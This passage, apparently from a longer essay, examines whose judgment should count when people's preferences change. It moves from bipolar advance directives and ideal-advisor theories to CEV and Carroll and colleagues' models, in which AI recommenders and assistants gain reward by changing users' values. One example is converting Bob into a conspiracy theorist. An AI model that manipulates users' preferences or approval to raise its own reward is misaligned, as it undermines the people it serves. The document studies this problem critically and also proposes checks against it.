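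These directives give authority to the earlier judgment, but the person who writes one, unlike Paul's prospective parent, has usually been through the change before. Someone with bipolar disorder may have recovered from several episodes of mania or depression, seen what the episodes did to their judgment, and had to live with the results.

In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed a survey of people on a British charity's mailing list. Of 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 77 per cent thought self-binding directives were a good idea, 13 per cent were undecided and 10 per cent were against. The researchers then studied the reasons that 565 of them gave. Among supporters, 89 per cent said that illness distorts their thinking. Several described becoming a different person, and one, who already had such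 an arrangement, wrote, "It gives back the power to me." A third of the 565 had experienced involuntary detention, including 36 per cent of supporters and 25 per cent of opponents.

These figures probably overstate how popular the directives are among patients generally. Only 5.6 per cent of the people who received the survey completed it, and most of those who did were white British and well educated. The question also began with the remark that some people think such a statement is a good idea. Agreeing with the idea is also much easier than signing a directive or still endorsing it after staff have enforced it.

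Ethicists have worried that doctors might enforce a directive too early, while the patient is still competent to decide. Only 12 respondents raised this concern. Most respondents seemed to think of severe illness as a clear break, after which they could no longer make the decision. Far more respondents worried about practical matters, above all that a directive might go out of date. A person can change their mind for good reasons while well but forget to amend the document, which then locks them into their earlier choice. An expiry date would reduce that risk.

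Among the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 26 said their thinking when ill was still valid. One described mania as a happy, productive state in which they moved their life on in ways that would be impossible in hospital. This person wanted treatment for severe depression, which they found far more destructive, but not for mania. They expected a psychiatrist to press them to accept both. If doctors would enforce a patient's advance request for treatment but not a request to be left alone when manic, they are deferring to the patient's earlier judgment only when they agree with it.

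## Judging by the self one would be if fully informed

A person who signs a self-binding directive lets one of her selves overrule another. Some philosophers would instead ask what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and thought about them carefully, hoping to correct both her ignorance before the change and her bias after it.

In Richard Brandt's 1979 version, a person tests their desires by repeatedly and vividly calling the relevant facts to mind, without being swayed by anyone's prestige or by rewards, and seeing which desires survive. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't realise they are incompatible. If she could picture the marriage accurately, she would probably stop wanting it.

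On Peter Railton's 1986 account, what is good for a person is what she would want her actual self to want if she had full and vivid information about her situation and made no mistakes in reasoning. Philosophers call views of this kind *ideal-advisor theories*, because the informed self acts as an adviser to the actual one. What the informed self wants for herself can differ from what is good for the actual self. Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up when it starts, but her informed self already knows and has no wish to look.

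David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks a person's good depends on her desires should prefer the informed ones. He compares this to replacing a watch's battery, which makes sense only because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. Sobel replies that the adviser can be right or wrong about what each option would be like. If a person has a false picture of an option, she wants the option as she imagines it, which she won't get.

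### A version for AI

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) adapted the idea for an AI system powerful enough to determine humanity's future. It proposed that the system first work out what people would agree in wanting if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured further together. This is humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV. The AI would then act on the result, which might include replacing itself with something people would like better.

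In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him, because he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this a short-distance extrapolation, since Fred would readily agree once someone explained. At medium distance, Fred would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. At long distance, the present Fred would not understand his own extrapolated wishes.

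Yudkowsky suggests trusting our distant future selves more when they forbid something than when they demand it. Suppose they would very probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody can grasp now. That might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not urging them to fill their lives with cheesecake. Later in the essay, he doubts whether this rule belongs in the AI's initial instructions.

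Yudkowsky also considers appointing a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no before the AI acted. But he points out that if people in 1800 had seen the America of 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge with today's values might therefore veto a real improvement. If the AI first educated the judge until the outcome looked acceptable, the judge's yes would be much weaker evidence. Yudkowsky leaves open whether the system would need such a judge. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* later presented CEV as a goal only for developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated targets.

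### One adviser for many lives

Sobel's defence of informed desires requires an accurate forecast of each life, but fifteen years earlier he had argued that nobody could have one. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) called the approach "unworkable". In a passage that Villiger quotes, he describes experiences that show people the importance of facts they already knew. Before such an experience, they were "dead to the import" of those facts. If parenthood is like this, as Paul also thinks, even an adviser with complete information about parents would have to become one to learn its value.

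Suppose the adviser becomes fully informed by living every possible life in turn. Sobel's counterexample to this method is a first kiss. After a few lives that each include one, she can no longer find out what a first kiss would be like for someone who had never kissed anyone. In the same way, if she had raised a child, she could not then find out what a child-free life is like for a woman who had never had one.

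Sobel therefore considers an adviser who forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. But she would judge each life from a viewpoint that no one living that life has. She might remember a parent's joy without being able to feel it as the parent did. The process might also drive her mad, or leave her so used to perfection that she thought her ordinary self would be better off dead.

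A person may also have more than one informed adviser. In Pettigrew's Happy Parent case, the woman's informed self before the adoption might recommend the child-free life, while her informed self afterwards might recommend the child. Choosing between them raises the original question of whether to judge by the earlier or later self, and averaging their advice requires the weights that caused problems for Pettigrew.

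Connie Rosati made two related objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. The first concerns the authority of the fully informed self as an adviser. To understand how a blunt woman's remarks hurt her friends, her adviser needs empathy. If the woman has none, she may not care what this more sensitive adviser wants for her. The second objection concerns comparing different lives. A person can choose between liquorice and peach ice cream without her tastes changing, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention and one of stubborn insensitivity partly determines her sensibilities. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own from which to prefer either.

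Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He also notes that her arguments don't affect theories that require only as much information as the person can take in. As for authority, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a 1997 thesis by Beaulieu, argues that a person's ideals are already part of what motivates her. If the blunt woman would like to be kinder, her adviser's empathy isn't wholly foreign to her, but this argument doesn't help if she has no such wish.

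A more general reply is that Sobel demands perfection. *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of his argument on the forum LessWrong, says that most of its force comes from the premise that the adviser must never err. People already compare lives imperfectly, and an adviser who was usually right would still be useful. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on the same forum that crazy88 co-wrote, makes a similar point about Yudkowsky's proposal. Railton needs a definition of a person's good that works in every case, whereas an AI needs only a good enough method of finding it. The post suggests simulating many versions of a person who have developed differently, and letting them vote and bargain. No version would then have to remember every life, but none could compare all the lives either, and somebody would have to decide which versions to include.

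Sobel still thought in 2009 that informed-desire accounts were the most plausible available. His objections to them are strongest for transformative choices, where a person would learn to care about different things in each life.

Yudkowsky gives a bolder reply in the comments on the LessWrong post. He denies that the best judge of a life is always someone who has lived it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want an AI to count that as a reason to give him any. He would rather have his future selves' experiences, including the satisfaction of their new desires, judged by his present values.

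This handles the heroin case, but it again relies on the person's judgment before the change, only with a better forecast. The childless woman could foresee how much she would love the child and still prefer her volunteering. And if someone's present values are the result of deprivation, even a perfect forecast may not change them. The women Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh would have gained a great deal from knowing how other people lived, but a woman who had learned to care little about her own health might hear all of it and still not ask for anything.

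### Reflection in a different order

All these proposals assume that careful reflection would lead a person to one particular set of values. Joe Carlsmith doubts this in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). In ordinary life, what a person comes to value depends a lot on whom she meets and what she reads first, and he suspects that the order would still matter even if she eventually learned everything.

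A toy example shows how the order in which someone reads could affect her final view. A reader starts at 0 on a scale where positive numbers are altruistic and negative ones egoistic. One book would move her 3 points towards altruism and another 3 points towards egoism, but she halves the effect of any book that contradicts her current view. If she reads the altruist's book first, she moves to +3 and then back to +1.5. If she reads the egoist's book first, she ends at −1.5. Rereading both books in the same order widens the gap, leaving her at +3 or −3.

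Carlsmith is discussing the view that a person's idealised attitudes *determine* what is valuable for them. On that view, it is hard to say what would make the halving a bias to be removed, because there is no independent truth about value by which to judge an evaluative habit. Someone who believes in objective values can say that the best route is the one that leads to those values, but still has to work out which route that is.

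Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing a procedure and finds a problem with each. Full information doesn't settle how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition. The person's present views about reflection may conflict, or may be mistaken, as when someone favours a method that would fix her beliefs before she had learned much. And if she leaves the choice to her idealised self, she needs to know which idealised self to ask. Almost any process could leave her believing that the process was the right one, so Carlsmith concludes that this kind of self-approval is too easy to obtain. For example, a person brainwashed into wanting only paperclips might well describe the brainwashing as seeing the light.

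His best example involves a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors and reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Should her ideal self have read it? She now thinks the novel would corrupt her, but after reading it she would think it had shown her a better way to live. Even though she can predict her conversion with certainty, she can't work out from that which view is right.

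Different routes might converge after enough reflection, though so far this is only a hope. Carlsmith finds more comfort in partial agreement, since none of the selves he might plausibly become would want to torture cats or spend its resources eating bricks. A commenter on his essay suggests improving oneself in small steps, so that each version approves the next, and Carlsmith thinks this a reasonable rule of thumb. It rules out some sudden conversions, but Ullmann-Margalit's drifters also changed one acceptable step at a time, and the first version of a person might be appalled by the tenth. Carlsmith concludes that people should treat their hypothetical selves as advisers and take responsibility for choosing which to follow.

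### When the adviser is made, not imagined

When an AI system explains a decision to a user until she can judge it, she partly becomes her own ideal adviser. The longer the explanation, the more these objections apply to a real person.

Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines. This other self can compare what the machines compute only to happiness, or perhaps abstract jazz, and admits that he can't explain its appeal to the present Carlsmith. An AI with a plan this strange would have to teach its user new concepts, and perhaps new ways of feeling, before her opinion of the plan would be useful, and by then she would be a different person.

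The system also chooses the order in which it explains the topics. Ten topics can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders. If some orders reliably end in approval and developers reward approval, training will tend to favour those orders, even if every statement in the explanation is true.

An explanation can lead someone to approve of a plan in at least three ways, which an invented example helps to distinguish. An AI system advises a farmer called Marta to stop draining her lower fields and let them return to marsh. The plan is based on models of soil, prices and weather that she couldn't have built herself.

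Marta may approve because she has *learned a fact*. She still wants the farm to stay solvent, as she did before, but the system has shown her that salt water will ruin the lower fields within twelve years, while payments for restoring the marsh would support the rest of the farm.

Or she may have *seen what she already valued*. Marta has always said that the farm must stay whole. When she answers the system's question about why, she notices that all her reasons are about her children being able to live nearby. They could do that with the marsh payments, but not if she kept every field.

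Finally, she may have *come to value something new*. For weeks the system tells her about the eels and wading birds that lived there before the land was drained, and sends her out at dawn to listen. She comes to love the marsh for its own sake, and would now flood the fields even if it meant losing the farm.

In all three cases Marta approves and says she now understands. In some rough notes on changing one's values, Brewer makes a similar distinction between correcting beliefs, clarifying concepts and deeply changing values. Brewer is fairly comfortable with corrections of fact, but isn't sure she would wave a wand to become the person she will be after her values change.

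The second and third cases are not sharply distinct. Railton argues that new information can move a person only if something in her was already disposed to respond to it, so perhaps Marta had always been capable of loving a marsh. That is probably true, but Yudkowsky was also capable of loving heroin, and being disposed to acquire a value is different from already having it.

### What a developer could check

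The factual case is the easiest to check. An independent soil scientist can test the claim about salt. The developer can also test whether approval depends on the facts, by running a trial in which some farmers hear explanations of sound plans and others hear explanations of plans in which the testers have planted a serious flaw. (The farmers should know that it is a trial and that no one will flood anything.) If 80 per cent approve of the sound plans and 72 per cent approve of the flawed ones, their approval is nearly as weak as evidence as Stevie's approval of his implant. If only 20 per cent approve of the flawed plans, it is much better evidence.

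Carlsmith discusses a related criterion, that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. A developer could apply it by having the system argue to one group for draining the marsh and to another for restoring it. If both groups are persuaded, their agreement means little. But Carlsmith notes that the criterion misses cases like the egoist novel, which persuades through its content. The criterion also casts doubt on people's love of their home towns, since most of them would have loved another town had they grown up there.

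To check whether Marta has discovered a value she already held, someone has to ask her about it before the explanation starts. Without mentioning marshes, an interviewer could ask whether she would rather keep every field and have her children far away, or keep half the fields and have them next door. If she picks the second, her later account of what she cares about has some support. If she picks the first, the explanation may have changed her, or she may have answered carelessly. The evidence is weaker than in the factual case because the questions may suggest an answer, so the system under test shouldn't write them.

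A developer can also detect new values, at least roughly. Researchers could ask farmers, before and after the explanation, how much they would give to protect a marsh in another country that doesn't affect their own land. They could compare farmers who had weeks of conversation with others who read the same facts in two pages, much as researchers already measure how chatbots shift people's attitudes. A third group could hear the long version in a different order. If the groups gave similar answers before the explanation and very different ones after it, something besides the facts influenced them.

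Even then, the extra weeks might only have made the facts vivid, and Brandt and Railton both count vividness as part of being well informed. Carlsmith gives the case of a man who would rather buy a grand piano than save several lives, but would change his mind if he properly imagined those lives. Few people would call that manipulation. The comparison can show that Marta changed and roughly what changed her, but a questionnaire cannot show whether she now sees the marsh more clearly or has merely grown fond of it.

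A cautious developer could count approval only when people give it after the short version, and treat a plan as undecided if they approve only after the long one. This resembles Yudkowsky's rule for dealings between people: if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, nobody should claim to be acting on his behalf. The developer's policy would protect Marta from weeks of skilful persuasion, but it would also exclude changes of heart that take time. Two pages of facts would not have led many people in 1800 to accept interracial marriage.

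## A recommender that turns its user into a conspiracy theorist

The checks on Marta's approval come after an AI system has proposed a plan, but the system also needs a rule for choosing what to propose. Developers usually give it a fixed reward function, although *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that people's preferences change over time. Carroll and colleagues, who invented the example of Alice and her diet assistant, built a mathematical model in which the rewards come from a person whom the AI can change. They then compared eight rules for deciding whose judgment the AI should serve.

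### A reward function that the AI can change

The standard model is a *Markov decision process*. The world is in some state *s*, the AI takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state. A single reward function *R* scores each step. A *policy* is a rule for what the AI does in every situation, and the best policy has the highest expected total score over a fixed number of steps, called the *horizon*.

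The new model, a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, adds a variable θ (theta) for the person's state of mind. This covers anything that affects how they would rate a step, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Each state of mind has its own reward function, written Rθ. The AI's action now affects the person as well as the world:

P(next *s* and next θ, given the present *s*, θ and *a*)

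One step can therefore have several scores, because different states of mind may rate it differently. This causes no trouble if they all favour the same policy. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if they don't, which means that:

no single policy maximises the expected total of Rθ over all the steps for every reachable θ

Each θ here scores the whole sequence, including steps where the person is in a different state of mind. A state of mind is reachable if at least one policy has some chance of producing it.

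Their main example is Bob, who uses a recommender that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows him conspiracy theories, he is a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If it then does nothing, he goes back to his old self. His ratings for a single step are:

| Who is judging | The system does nothing | The system shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob before exposure | 10 | −100 |
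| Bob after exposure | −100 | 100 |

Before exposure, Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he somehow becomes a conspiracy theorist. After exposure, he wants it always to show them, even if he stops believing in them. No policy is best by both sets of ratings, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

### When changing Bob starts to pay

Suppose the AI maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, where Bob gives each rating as he is at that step. This is the *real-time* objective, and a recommender that maximises long-run clicks comes close to it. Bob starts out unexposed to conspiracy theories.

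| Horizon | Total for doing nothing throughout | Total for showing conspiracies throughout |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 10 | −100 |
| Two steps | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| Three steps | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

Over *H* steps, doing nothing earns 10*H* and converting Bob earns 100*H* − 200. Mixed plans never beat the better of these two, mainly because a converted Bob rates a step without conspiracies at −100. So the system leaves Bob alone if it plans for one or two steps and converts him if it plans for three or more, with the advantage of converting him growing as *H* increases.

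A defender of the real-time objective could accept this result. If the numbers are right, Bob dislikes one recommendation and enjoys all the others, so perhaps he is better off. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes that well-being adds up over time and that the converted Bob's 100 is on the same scale as the original Bob's 10. The second assumption was also a problem for Pettigrew's sums. If we divide the converted Bob's ratings by 100, he still prefers conspiracies, but each one adds only 1 to the total. Converting him then never gives a higher total than leaving him as he was, however long the horizon.

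If the unexposed Bob knew that the system was planning for a thousand steps, he could object more strongly by rating the first conspiracy at −100,000, which would outweigh everything the converted Bob would gain. But the converted Bob could then inflate his own ratings, and neither would have a reason to stop.

### How far ahead the system looks

Carroll and colleagues prove a general theorem about problems similar to Bob's. In these problems, a person has two possible states of mind, an original one and a changed one, and the AI can cause the change but cannot undo it. (Bob's case falls just outside the theorem because he can change back.) The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and no randomness. Suppose the changed person could give a higher average rating per step than the original person would give under any policy that left them unchanged. Then, under the real-time objective,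 every best policy changes the person if the horizon is long enough.

The proof works because changing someone causes a fixed loss, while the gain afterward keeps accumulating. Getting the person into the right situation takes a limited number of steps, and they may hate every one of them. After that, the system gains a little on average at each step, so over enough steps the gains exceed any finite loss. For example, if Bob rated his first conspiracy at −1,000,000 and every other number stayed the same, the system would score higher by converting him over any horizon of at least 11,113 steps, which is less than four months at a hundred recommendations a day.

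An obvious remedy is to make the system *myopic*, so that it maximises only the person's rating of the current step. A myopic recommender doesn't show conspiracy theories to the unexposed Bob, since 10 is more than −100. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing them to him, because the ratings he would give after recovering aren't part of what it maximises.

Myopia also creates bad incentives. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the user trust the recommendations less later. A system that looks one step ahead will show the headline every time, while one that looks further ahead can account for the lost trust. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was among YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon might also let a recommender discover how to make people addicted, which takes many steps.

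Neither a longer nor a shorter horizon is reliably safer. In one of their constructed examples, doing nothing earns a reward of 1 per step. Influence earns −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9 at the third, falling by 1 each step after that, like a craze that wears off. Influence is the best policy for horizons from 6 to 15 steps, but not for shorter or longer ones.

It can be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Suppose a recommender picks the video that it predicts will lead to the most watching time over the rest of the session. It makes one choice at a time, but the prediction depends on what it will recommend afterwards. If its developers repeatedly retrain it on the results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will converge on the policy a long-term planner would choose.

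### Whose ratings should count

The other six objectives change whose ratings the system adds up. The table shows what a system with a three-step horizon would do to Bob under all eight objectives. In the last column, Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | If Bob starts unexposed | If Bob starts converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob as he is at each step | Convert him | Keep him converted |
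| Myopic | Bob as he is now, for this step only | Leave him alone | Keep him converted |
| Final | Bob as he is at the end | Convert him | Keep him converted |
| Initial | Bob as he was at the start | Leave him alone | Keep him converted |
| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have been at each step without the AI | Leave him alone | Show one more conspiracy, then stop |
| Constrained | Bob as he is at each step, but the AI may not alter his state of mind | Leave him alone | Stop |
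| Privileged | One Bob chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Agreement of all selves | Every Bob he could become | Leave him alone | Stop |

The *final* objective counts only the later judgment. It is appealing because people often understand an experience better in hindsight. But a system that pursues it will convert Bob even if it has only one step, because the converted Bob will rate that step at 100, while an unconverted Bob would have rated doing nothing at 10. The recommendation is purely self-ratifying, since Bob's horror beforehand doesn't reduce the total.

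### Obeying the first self

Using the *initial* self's ratings seems to remove the system's incentive to change Bob, because his later ratings don't count. This does protect him if he starts unexposed. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one. Even if he recovered by chance and asked it to stop, it would convert him again, because only his initial ratings count. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking him again every few months might not help, because the system would have kept him a conspiracy theorist in the meantime.

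A system can also lock in someone's preferences by preventing them from finding out what else they might enjoy. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot helping a person in the cooking game Overcooked, where players put onions into pots and carry finished soups to the counter. The person comes to like whichever job they do. If they start out caring only about carrying soups, a robot that serves the initial self has a reason to stop them from putting an onion in a pot, since they might come to like it. Under the real-time objective, the robot has a reason to get them to like adding onions, because each soup needs three and they would have more to enjoy. It may block the plates until the person starts adding onions and comes to love doing it.

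The initial objective also fails in a stranger way, which Carroll and colleagues illustrate with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the example, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though he knows it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it.

An assistant that acts on the initial Derek's judgment will push him into poetry, because that is what he most wants. He then becomes someone who rates his life at −10 at every step, and the assistant keeps encouraging him. It would do the same if the poet rated his life at −10,000, because it ignores his ratings after the change. So a system that follows someone's earlier judgment can still change their values or leave them with a result they cannot bear. The assistant changes what Derek wants only as a side effect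 of giving him what he first wanted.

Under the real-time objective, the assistant leaves Derek alone, which seems right. Under the final objective, the best policy is almost absurd. The assistant encourages him until the last step and then stops, so that he gives up poetry, recovers his old ambition, and looks back with approval on years he hated.

Derek wants a change that would make him miserable, whereas Pettigrew's happy parent did not want the change that would delight her. Anyone who thinks the government should respect her refusal but the assistant should ignore his ambition needs a reason for treating their earlier judgments differently. One possible reason is that respecting her refusal means not interfering, whereas carrying out his wish means working to change him. That reason gives special importance to what would have happened without the AI.

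### Measuring against doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues use this *no-intervention baseline* to define influence. They assume that the AI always has the option of doing nothing. A policy influences the person if:

P(sequence of θs, given the policy) ≠ P(sequence of θs, given that the AI does nothing)

The person's values may change with or without the AI, so the question is whether the AI affects how they change. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person. Nobody has to intend the influence, so Derek's assistant has one even though its objective is only to give him what he asked for.

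The *natural shifts* objective scores each step by the values the person would have held at that time if the AI had done nothing. This loosens the lock-in because the scoring can change as people's values naturally develop. If Bob starts converted, he would recover after one step without the AI, so the system shows him one more conspiracy, which he currently values, and then stops. But this works only if the baseline stays fixed from the start. If the system replans at each step and resets the baseline to start from Bob's current state of mind, it will show him another conspiracy every time.

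Natural shifts do not help Derek, because without the assistant he would have remained an unfulfilled man who dreamed of being a poet. The values he would have held favour making him one, and the assistant satisfies them by changing the values he actually has.

The *constrained* objective closes that gap by maximising the person's real-time ratings using only policies that let their values develop exactly as they would have otherwise. This protects both Bob and Derek, but it would also rule out a tutor who made a pupil curious about chemistry, or a therapy chatbot that helped someone stop hating themselves. Since almost any long conversation affects someone's state of mind a little, a strict version might leave the system with nothing it is allowed to do.

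With the *privileged* objective, the designer chooses one set of values and scores everything by them. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is one example, as are methods that try to infer what people would want without their cognitive biases. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this objective if the designer chooses well. But choosing well requires already knowing whether to trust the earlier or the later self. Even a sensible choice of values can lead the system to change the person into someone who no longer holds them, as in Derek's case.

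### When every self agrees

The last objective, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, avoids choosing. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every reachable self expects it to be at least as good as doing nothing:

expected total of Rθ under the policy ≥ expected total of Rθ if the AI does nothing, for every reachable θ

Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it cannot improve for any self without making it worse for another. This extends the both-times test to every self the person might become, including those the person never becomes under that policy.

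The rule allows the system only to do nothing in Bob's case, because the unexposed Bob vetoes every conspiracy. But the rule does not always favour inaction. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and the AI can encourage either. Each future self would prefer its own career, but all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst. So the system may encourage either career, though it has no basis for choosing between them.

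*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) goes too far in objecting that inaction always satisfies this rule and so makes it trivial. Doing nothing always passes the first part, because it is at least as good as itself, but in Taylor's case it fails the second, because every self would prefer either career. The practical worry is still a good one, because the more selves a person could become, the more likely it is that one of them will object.

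Carroll and colleagues also see excessive caution as the rule's main weakness, but one of their examples suggests that the rule can also permit too much. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, so he rates his situation at −1. An AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three units and, because he always falls one short of his target, drinks two. The original Charlie would rate drinking two units at 0, a perfect score. The anxious Charlie rates it at −5, because he is worried and still short of his new target, but he would rate drinking only one unit even lower. Every self prefers the policy to doing nothing, so the rule allows the AI to frighten Charlie, even though he ends up rating his life lower than he did before. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess. The both-times test went wrong in the same way in Pettigrew's Unhappy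 Parent case.

Carroll and colleagues could reply that it is worse to override a preference both selves share. In their example, a person in one state of mind rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while in another they rate inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both selves prefer inaction, but a system that maximises real-time reward will influence the person anyway, because the second self gives everything higher ratings. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect the shared preference. Pettigrew's example of the two dessert pills suggests the opposite. The disagreement is about whether an AI should follow a person's preferences or maximise how highly the person will value what they get. Both views can be stated precisely in the model, but the model doesn't determine which is right.

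### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk causing unwanted influence or are too averse to risk, often to the point of recommending inaction. That is roughly right for their examples, although Charlie's case suggests that even the most cautious-looking rule can have both faults to some degree. Still, the examples are small problems designed to expose failures, and the researchers themselves decided which outcomes counted as undesirable. The failures prove that none of the eight objectives works everywhere, but not that a ninth would fail.

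A second story with the same numbers leads to a more general argument. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and being nudged at −100. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she rates being left alone at −100 and being nudged at 100. If the nudges stop, she becomes tired again.

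Mathematically, Diana's case is identical to Bob's. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but would be glad if the trainer got Diana to exercise. Others would say she has a right to stay inactive. No objective that uses only the numbers can satisfy people who want Bob left alone and Diana changed, because it must treat the two cases alike. This is true of the eight objectives on the list and of any that might be invented later.

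The argument assumes that each case is described completely, but both descriptions leave out a great deal. Bob now believes things that are false, while Diana may have learned something true about how exercise makes her feel. Either fact might justify treating them differently. Carroll and colleagues accept that a richer description could help but doubt that developers could capture everything relevant, especially for a system that talks to millions of people about subjects from hobbies to politics.

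Writing the problem in a different mathematical form doesn't avoid the choice either. Once someone has picked an objective, they can always turn the problem back into an ordinary one with a fixed reward by including the whole history in the description of the current state. So changing preferences don't prevent a computer from finding the best policy, but someone has to decide what "best" means before it starts.

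Doing nothing isn't necessarily the safe choice for a developer who can't decide. Like the both-times test, the agreement rule handles deprivation badly, because a woman in Andhra Pradesh who sees no point in a literacy class could veto any encouragement to go.

Carroll and colleagues are still fairly hopeful. They suggest that AI systems might manage acceptable trade-offs without an agreed definition of the best one, just as people mostly do an acceptable job of helping friends through changes of heart without a theory of whose judgment counts. That is plausible, but a friend usually has more information than the numbers in these examples provide, and can't try the same approach on a million other people.

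### Preferences the system has to guess

In the model, the AI knows every reward function a person could have and how its actions would change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because choosing an objective remains difficult even with perfect knowledge. In practice, a system has to infer what people want, often from what they do.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies one part of that problem. Methods that infer preferences from behaviour usually assume that people are already nearly as good as they can be at getting what they want. A chess beginner breaks this assumption, because her bad moves don't show that she wants to lose. In the paper's model, an observer watches a person who starts out acting badly by her own standards and improves with practice. The paper proves that some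 methods of inferring her preferences have guarantees, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

Their learner has the same underlying reward function throughout, so she gets better at pursuing it but never comes to want something else. A recommender would need to distinguish this kind of learning from a change in what the user wants. If Bob clicks on more conspiracy theories each week, his clicks alone may not show whether he is learning to find what he always enjoyed or the recommender is changing what he enjoys.

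Kanwal and Tran also treat preferences as hidden, but they give the person's beliefs a separate variable and separate the AI's actions from the way its designers present them, such as the layout of a screen. The belief variable could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's if the model records that the recommender has made Bob's beliefs less accurate. A rule against distorting beliefs would then protect Bob without stopping Diana's trainer. Someone would still have to decide which beliefs are accurate, and the rule would not cover changes that involve no false belief, such as learning to love a child or reading Carlsmith's egoist novel.

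### Preferences about one's own change

Carroll and colleagues' reward functions also cannot directly express what a person thinks about being changed. Bob can rate a recommendation at −100, but he can't specify that he would accept new political views if he reached them by reading both sides, but not if a machine had steered him to them. Such *meta-preferences* might help distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

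Kanwal and Tran bring meta-preferences into their model as limits on what the AI may do while it tries to improve the person's well-being. One limit concerns *inner coherence*. They divide preferences into momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values, and measure how far these conflict at each step. The running total must stay below a set tolerance:

conflict at step 0 + γ × conflict at step 1 + γ² × conflict at step 2 + … ≤ tolerance

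The discount γ is at most 1, so later conflict can count for less. Under this limit, an assistant that helps a man earn money for his family shouldn't fill his calendar until he never sees them.

But a wholehearted fanatic may have less inner conflict than most people. If the conversion itself went smoothly, Bob could pass this test more easily as a conspiracy theorist than as someone with ordinary doubts. A second limit, *reflective endorsement*, measures how dissatisfied the person is with the whole course of events, by the preferences they hold at the end. Converted Bob has no complaint by that standard. Because this limit again relies on the person's later judgment, a system can satisfy it by changing their preferences.

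Besides these two limits, Kanwal and Tran want to restrict manipulation and keep people's beliefs grounded in evidence. Those restrictions would have to provide most of Bob's protection. A cap on how far the AI may shift his preferences would help him, but the same cap would stop Diana's trainer, since her ratings change by as much as his. Kanwal and Tran present their model as a starting point and leave open how to set the tolerances. Meta-preferences can also change. Before exposure, Bob may want to form his opinions by weighing evidence, but afterwards he may want protection from the mainstream press.

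### What counts as doing nothing

A recommender has to show its user something, so it isn't clear what doing nothing would mean. Social media researchers have compared recommendation systems with a feed that lists the newest posts first, random recommendations and no platform at all. Carroll and colleagues treat serving ordinary news as doing nothing in their clickbait example, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

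The choice of baseline can change which recommender counts as influencing the user. Suppose Bob's friends post conspiracy theories all day. Compared with a newest-first feed, a recommender that hides these posts is influencing him, and one that shows them may not be. Compared with having no platform, the reverse could be true. A system constrained to limit its influence would therefore help to convert Bob under the first baseline and protect him under the second. Carroll and colleagues think extra caution about influence is needed in settings where the baseline is especially hard to define.

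A simulation makes the comparison easier, because researchers can run the same history with and without AI. In Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, the model is of a whole population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each user holds some values V. The assistant keeps a running estimate of them, M. Social conditions favour certain values, E, which change over time as economies and technologies do. At every step:

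- M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V, as the assistant updates its picture of the user.
- V moves a fraction α of the way towards M, as the assistant influences the user.
- V also moves a fraction *w* of the way towards E, as the user learns from experience.

Users also influence one another and explore at random. If we leave those two effects out and let E move a constant distance *v* at each step, the equations imply that the user's values will settle at a fixed distance behind E:

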